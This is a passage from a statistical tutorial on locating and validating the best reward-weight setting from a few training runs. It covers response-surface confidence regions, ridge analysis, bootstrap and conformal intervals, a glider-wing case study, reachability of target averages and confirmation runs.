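Refitting with other kinds of curve shows how much the argmax depends on the kind chosen. In the three-run example, the argmax ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 across a straight line, a quadratic, a decision tree and two Gaussian processes. The comparison is informative only if the curves behave differently away from the data, and at least one should be able to turn downwards. Even if the curves agree, they may be wrong, because they are all fitted to data with the same gaps, as Moskovitz and colleagues' refits were.

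### Confidence regions for the peak

Statisticians have studied the location of a fitted peak since the 1950s, when experimenters began to fit quadratics to industrial processes in order to find better operating conditions. They call the approach response-surface methodology. For several settings the quadratic is

f(x) = β₀ + βᵀx + xᵀBx,

where β is a list of slopes and B is a symmetric matrix of curvatures. The slope is zero at the stationary point, −½B⁻¹β. This is a maximum if all the eigenvalues of B (its curvatures along its principal directions) are negative. If all are positive it is a minimum, and if the signs differ it is a saddle point, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others.

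Box and Hunter constructed a confidence region for the stationary point in 1954. The idea is to ask, for each setting, whether noise could explain the difference between the fitted slope and zero. With g(x) = β + 2Bx for the fitted slope and V(x) for its covariance matrix, the region contains every x for which

g(x)ᵀV(x)⁻¹g(x)

is below a limit that depends on the confidence level.

In the three-run example, the fitted slope at a weight of w is 0.8 − w. If each score has a known standard deviation of 0.01, the slope of −0.2 at a weight of 1 has a standard error of 0.37, so it could easily be zero. The 95% region starts at a weight of 0.58 and has no upper end, because the data don't exclude a curve that bends upwards and has no peak.

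Gibb, Lu and Carter (2007) point out in *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Optimal Operating Conditions in Response Surface Methodology* that a neat confidence region around the stationary point may enclose a saddle point or a minimum, because the developer knows B only from the same noisy data. The stationary point may also lie far outside the tested range, where few experimenters would be willing to rely on the fit.

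Ridge analysis, which Hoerl introduced in 1959 and Draper refined in 1963, deals with a peak outside the tested region. It finds the best predicted setting at each distance r from the centre of the experiment by solving

(B − μI)x = −½β

for values of μ above the largest eigenvalue of B, where I is the identity matrix. Lowering μ towards that eigenvalue moves the solution outwards. The developer can then plot the highest predicted reward against r, together with its standard error, and see how much of the gain requires leaving the data. In the three-run example the centre is 0.4.

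| Distance from the centre | Best weight | Predicted evaluation reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.660 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.675 | 0.023 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.680 | 0.044 |

Going from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the prediction by 0.005 and nearly doubles its standard error. A developer who insists on going beyond the tested range could stop at 0.7 with almost no loss in the predicted value.

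Gibb and colleagues replace the stationary point with the highest point of the surface within the permitted region, which is what a developer wants. They estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping, or resampling the data to imitate repeated experiments.

1. Fit the curve and compute the residuals, the differences between the measured and fitted scores.
2. Divide each residual by √(1 − its run's leverage), because a fitted curve passes too close to runs with high leverage.
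3. Draw a new set of residuals at random with replacement, add them to the fitted scores, refit the curve and find its argmax within the permitted region.
4. Repeat the third step, for example 2,000 times.
5. Estimate the density of the resulting argmaxes, and draw the contour that encloses 95% of them.

In 500 simulated experiments with 13 runs each, the bootstrap regions were too small. For a dome-shaped surface, a region needed a nominal level of about 99.5% to include the true peak 90% of the time, and no level achieved more than about 91%. Increasing the number of resamples to 6,000 made no significant difference, but using 26 or 208 runs brought the regions closer to their nominal level. A developer with ten runs should therefore treat a bootstrap region as a minimum for the uncertainty. The region also assumes that the true surface belongs to the fitted class.

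The R package OptimaRegion applies the same idea to a thin plate spline, a flexible smooth surface. According to RDocumentation, it reports the convex hull of all the argmaxes. The hull can mislead when there are two separate peaks. In the earlier example with two interfering proxies, the refits would cluster around (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the hull would also include the worse settings between them. A density contour could leave those settings out because it can split into two pieces.

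With three runs and a quadratic there are no residuals to resample, because the curve passes exactly through every point. The developer has to supply a noise level from repeated runs of some similar policy. With a standard deviation of 0.01 for each score and weights limited to the range from 0 to 1, the argmax falls

- between 0.7 and 0.9 in 33% of repetitions,
- at the upper limit of 1 in 29%,
- inside the tested range in only 6%.

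### What the predicted reward is worth

The simplest check on the predicted reward is to compare it with the best measured run. In the three-run example, the quadratic predicts 0.68 at a weight of 0.8, and the best run scored 0.66, so the predicted gain is 0.02. Its standard error is 0.037, calculated directly from the three scores because the two figures share some noise and their standard errors can't simply be combined. The data are therefore compatible with a moderate gain or a moderate loss, even if the true curve is a quadratic. A predicted gain many times larger than the differences between runs would also be suspicious, because flexible curves often produce such values just outside the data.

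The optimizer's curse inflates the prediction at the argmax, and sample splitting is a simple remedy. The developer chooses a setting with one part of the runs and estimates its reward with the other part, whose noise had no influence on the choice. This works well for choosing among tested settings. If a developer runs twenty weights with one random seed, picks the best and repeats that weight with a new seed, the new score is an unbiased estimate of that weight's expected score. Splitting is less useful for an untested argmax, because the estimate from the other runs is still an extrapolation. There may also be too few runs to split. Half of ten runs is five, which can't determine the six coefficients of a quadratic in two settings.

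Inference on winners uses all the data and corrects for the selection by calculation. Suppose the winning estimate V has a normal error with standard deviation s, and the runner-up's independent estimate is L. The developer reports V only because it exceeded L, so V follows a normal distribution with everything below L cut off. The corrected value is the μ for which the observed V would be the median of that distribution:

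P(estimate > V | estimate > L, true value μ) = ½.

If V is one standard deviation above L, the corrected value is 0.31 standard deviations below V. If V is only a quarter of a standard deviation above L, the corrected value is 2.57 standard deviations below V, because a narrow win is weak evidence that the winner is good. Wins near a flat peak are usually narrow, so the correction will often be large and imprecise. Predictions from one fitted curve also have correlated errors, so the calculation needs their covariances. The correction accounts only for noise, so the corrected value will still be wrong if the curve has the wrong shape outside the data.

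### Prediction intervals after a search

Conformal prediction turns a predictor's past errors into an interval for a new result, without assuming that the errors are normal. In its simplest form, the developer sets aside n runs for calibration and fits the predictor μ and an uncertainty estimate σ to the others. For each calibration run they compute the score

|measured reward − μ(x)| / σ(x).

Let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, with the scores in increasing order. The interval μ(x) ± qσ(x) then contains the result of a new run with probability at least 1 − α. The only condition is that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. A 90% interval requires at least 9 calibration runs and a 95% interval at least 19, so a developer with ten runs in total can hardly use the method.

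A prediction interval's stated coverage does not hold for a setting chosen because its prediction is the highest. Suppose twenty settings have the same true reward, and their predictions have independent normal errors. An interval of 1.645 standard deviations on either side of a prediction contains the true reward 90% of the time. But the developer picks the setting with the largest positive error, and the probability that the largest of twenty errors stays within the interval is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

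If the developer knows how the selection changes the distribution of settings, they can compensate by giving each calibration run the weight

w(x) = (probability that the search proposes x) / (probability that the exploratory design produced x).

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*, worked out the weights for a search that depends on the training data. The user must be able to calculate the probability that the search proposes each input. A search that always returns the argmax gives all the probability to one setting, so runs elsewhere have a weight of zero and the interval becomes infinite. The method suits searches that choose inputs at random, favouring those with high predictions.

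Weighting the calibration runs doesn't add data near the chosen setting. Suppose nine calibration runs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the search draws its setting from the range between 0.9 and 1. About one calibration run lies in that range, and with one relevant run, the interval is finite only at coverage levels up to 50%.

### The glider-wing study

Fath Lipaei and colleagues tested several of these safeguards together. They had 150,000 simulations of glider wings from Tornado, a fast but simplified aerodynamic solver. Their predictor, an average of five neural networks, estimated 16 properties of a wing from six features of its shape, its speed and its angle to the airflow. They fitted it to 73,000 simulations and used another 15,000 to calibrate the intervals.

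A wing was acceptable only if several properties met their limits at once, so the researchers calibrated intervals for 14 properties together. Each calibration wing's score was its largest standardised error among the 14. The results below show the share of wings for which all 14 intervals contained the true values, at a nominal level of 95%. The stress test contained 12,000 wings from extreme or unusual parts of the data.

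| Intervals | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the five networks | 17.5% | 11.7% |
| Conformal, each property separately | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Conformal, all properties together | 94.7% | 73.8% |
| Same, calibrated by distance from the data | 95.0% | 91.1% |

The spread of the five networks' predictions was a poor guide to their error, even on ordinary wings. The conformal intervals were reliable on those wings but much less so on unusual ones. Using a larger multiplier for wings farther from the training data restored most of the coverage but made the intervals 55% wider in the stress test.

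The researchers then searched 16,384 new wing shapes at three speeds. The distance limit excluded 18% of them, and 2,998 satisfied every requirement. A wing had to satisfy the lift requirement across the whole interval, not just at the predicted value. Before running any further simulations, the researchers fixed a list of 20 wings from those with the best trade-offs among drag, bending load and directional stability. They then simulated each at the three speeds, for a total of 60 runs.

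The joint intervals contained all 14 results in 58 of the 60 runs, compared with 10 of 60 for the spread of the networks. Every run met the requirements, and every wing did at least as well as its cautious bounds on all three objectives. In the two misses, the wing's drag coefficient at the lowest speed was above its interval. The search had picked one of these wings for the lowest bending load and the other for the best directional stability, so both misses were at extremes of the search.

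Fath Lipaei and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't extend to wings chosen by a search, so the 58 successes describe only the wings tested. Each wing was used for three runs, so the 60 runs are less informative than runs on 60 separate designs would be. The researchers simulated only wings that had passed the checks, and without runs on some rejected wings, nobody can tell how much harm the distance limit prevented.

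A developer training policies has a much harder problem, because the solver gives the same answer every time and 150,000 simulations cover eight variables far better than ten noisy training runs cover two. The easiest practice to transfer is fixing the choice, the predicted value and the interval before measuring.

### Whether a policy can reach the target

When the operating point is a set of target values, the developer should check whether any policy could reach them all at once. Saved answers from the starting model are enough for a rough test.

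Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models*, studied how to adjust a generative model until the averages of chosen statistics match set values. Let h(y) be the list of proxy rewards for an answer y, and let h* be the target for their averages. Under mild conditions, the distribution that meets the target with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model π₀ is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(αᵀh(y)).

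This policy can give the same answers as before, but each one becomes more or less likely depending on its proxy rewards. The list α contains one multiplier for each reward. ξ-PPO, the algorithm from the case study, targets a policy of this form because it minimises the KL divergence subject to the same kind of condition.

The developer can estimate α from N answers of the starting model by maximising

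αᵀh* − log[(1/N) Σ exp(αᵀh(yₙ))].

Any local maximum of this function is also its global maximum, so standard software finds the maximum if one exists. The maximum value estimates the solution's KL divergence from the starting model, which is the smallest possible for a policy with those average rewards. If the estimate is larger than the KL divergence at which the exploratory runs began to overoptimise, the target is risky even though a policy can reach it.

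For a single reward that is either 0 or 1, the multiplier has a formula. If a share p of the starting model's answers earn the reward,

α = log[h*(1 − p) / ((1 − h*)p)].

With p = 0.4, different targets give the following results.

| Target average | Multiplier | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| 0.95 | 3.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 7.31 | 0.91 |
| 1 | No finite value | 0.92 |

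To reach an average of exactly 1, the policy must never give an answer that scores 0, and no finite multiplier can achieve that. A target above 1 has no solution. In both cases the software keeps increasing the multiplier until it reaches a size or time limit. Diverging multipliers therefore mean the target is at or beyond the edge of what reweighting the sampled answers can achieve. With several rewards, Smith and colleagues require h* to lie inside the convex hull of the sampled score lists. Conflicting targets, such as high completeness with high brevity, can fall outside it.

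A policy that responds to prompts can change how it answers them but not which prompts people send. If the developer pools the answers to all prompts, the reweighting can raise the average by favouring easy prompts, which makes the target look more attainable than it is. The developer can avoid this by drawing several answers to each prompt, computing the logarithm separately for each prompt and averaging the results. For a single reward, a quick upper limit on the reweighted average is what the policy would get by always giving the best sampled answer to each prompt.

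If the developer has evaluation rewards for the same saved answers, they can average them with weights proportional to exp(αᵀh(yₙ)). This gives a second estimate of the evaluation reward of the least-KL policy at the target, without using the fitted surface. The estimate becomes unreliable when a few answers carry most of the weight. For normally distributed rewards, raising the average by k standard deviations reduces N answers to an effective sample of about N exp(−k²). With 10,000 answers, the effective sample is about 183 for k = 2 and about 1 for k = 3.

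A failed test doesn't prove that the target is impossible, because training can produce answers that the starting model gives too rarely to appear in a sample. Smith and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew a solution existed, but with 100,000 samples and more than 30 simultaneous targets, the sample version usually had none. The problem is much easier with two or three proxy rewards. Passing the test doesn't guarantee success either, since training may not find the reweighted distribution. When Smith and colleagues adjusted an image model to produce six kinds of animal equally often, the distance between the actual and intended shares fell from 0.306 to 0.108.

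### The confirmation run

Ideally, a confirmation run uses a smaller budget than the final run, under conditions known to give similar results. Before it starts, the developer should write down the predicted reward, its standard error and the result that would make them abandon the chosen point.

Afterwards, the developer should first check that the policy reached any target values, since a miss would leave the prediction untested. If there was no miss, a reasonable measure of the discrepancy is

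z = (measured reward − predicted reward) / √(s² + σ²),

where s is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds and σ is the standard error of the prediction. A value of z below −2 or above 2 is good evidence that the predictor is wrong. A result much better than predicted counts too, because the true peak may then be somewhere else.

In the three-run example, s is 0.01 and σ is 0.044, so any result between 0.59 and 0.77 is compatible with the prediction, which makes the prediction hard to refute. If the run scores 0.62, the result fits the prediction but is 0.04 worse than the best tested setting. The standard error of the difference between two single runs is 0.014, so the shortfall is probably real. The developer should compare the new run with the best old run as well as with the prediction, and use the better setting whether or not the result fits the prediction.

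Now suppose the run scores 0.44, as it would on the cubic curve from the earlier example. Then z is about −5.4, and the quadratic can't be right. A quadratic refitted to all four runs misses two of them by 0.036, more than three times the noise, and moves the peak to 0.49. A cubic passes through all four and puts the peak at 0.57, with a predicted reward of 0.663. Both peaks are now between tested settings, and the run at 0.6 has already scored 0.66, so there is little to gain from searching further.

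Experimenters who use response-surface methods expect to go through several such rounds. The textbook chapter *Steepest Ascent and Ridge Analysis* describes collecting data near the current operating conditions, fitting a model, moving to better conditions and repeating while the budget lasts. *Response-Surface Methods in R, Using rsm* likewise emphasises sparse designs that the experimenter extends piece by piece. A developer who plans for this would reserve some compute for runs around the first argmax instead of using it all on the initial set.

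Bayesian optimisation automates the rounds by training next where μ(x) + κσ(x) is highest. With the same Gaussian process and κ = 2 that gave a cautious choice of about 0.61 in the three-run example, this optimistic rule picks a weight of 1.0, the upper limit, because the uncertainty is greatest there. A run at that weight would score −0.30 on the cubic curve and 0.72 on the curve that levels off. The developer would learn a lot from either result, so 1.0 is a good choice for a low-compute exploratory run, but it is a very poor choice for the final policy.

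Wen and colleagues limit this kind of search to a fixed pool of candidate mixtures spread across the whole space. With a similar pool of reward settings, the developer can exclude dangerous combinations before the search starts.

### The checks in order of cost

The table applies the checks, in order of increasing effort, to the weight of 0.8 that maximises the quadratic in the three-run example. It assumes a noise level of 0.01.

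| Check | Cost | Result at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | None | Outside the tested range of 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Distance | None | 0.2 from the nearest run, the same as the spacing between runs |
| Leverage | None | 19, compared with 1 at each run |
| Other curves | Seconds of computing | Argmax anywhere from 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Confidence region for the peak | Seconds of computing | From 0.58 upwards, with no upper end |
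| Predicted gain over the best run | Seconds of computing | 0.02, with a standard error of 0.037 |
| Lower bound with κ = 2 | Seconds of computing | 0.59, below the best run's 0.66 |
| Reachability, if 0.8 is a target value | Sampling and scoring answers | Depends on the starting model |
| Confirmation run | One training run | Refutes the prediction if below 0.59 or above 0.77 |

The distance check alone would not have flagged a problem, because 0.8 is only one step beyond the last run. The leverage of 19 shows how much that step matters for a quadratic fit. A developer who had calculated the leverage when planning the runs could have moved one of them to a higher weight.

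If the noise level is only a guess, the developer should first repeat one of the three runs, since the confidence region, the standard errors and the lower bound all depend on the noise level. If there is enough compute for one more exploratory run, 0.8 is a sensible weight to try, because a quadratic, a cubic and a curve that levels off give clearly different predictions from 0.8 upwards. If there is only enough compute for the final policy, the developer should train it at 0.6.
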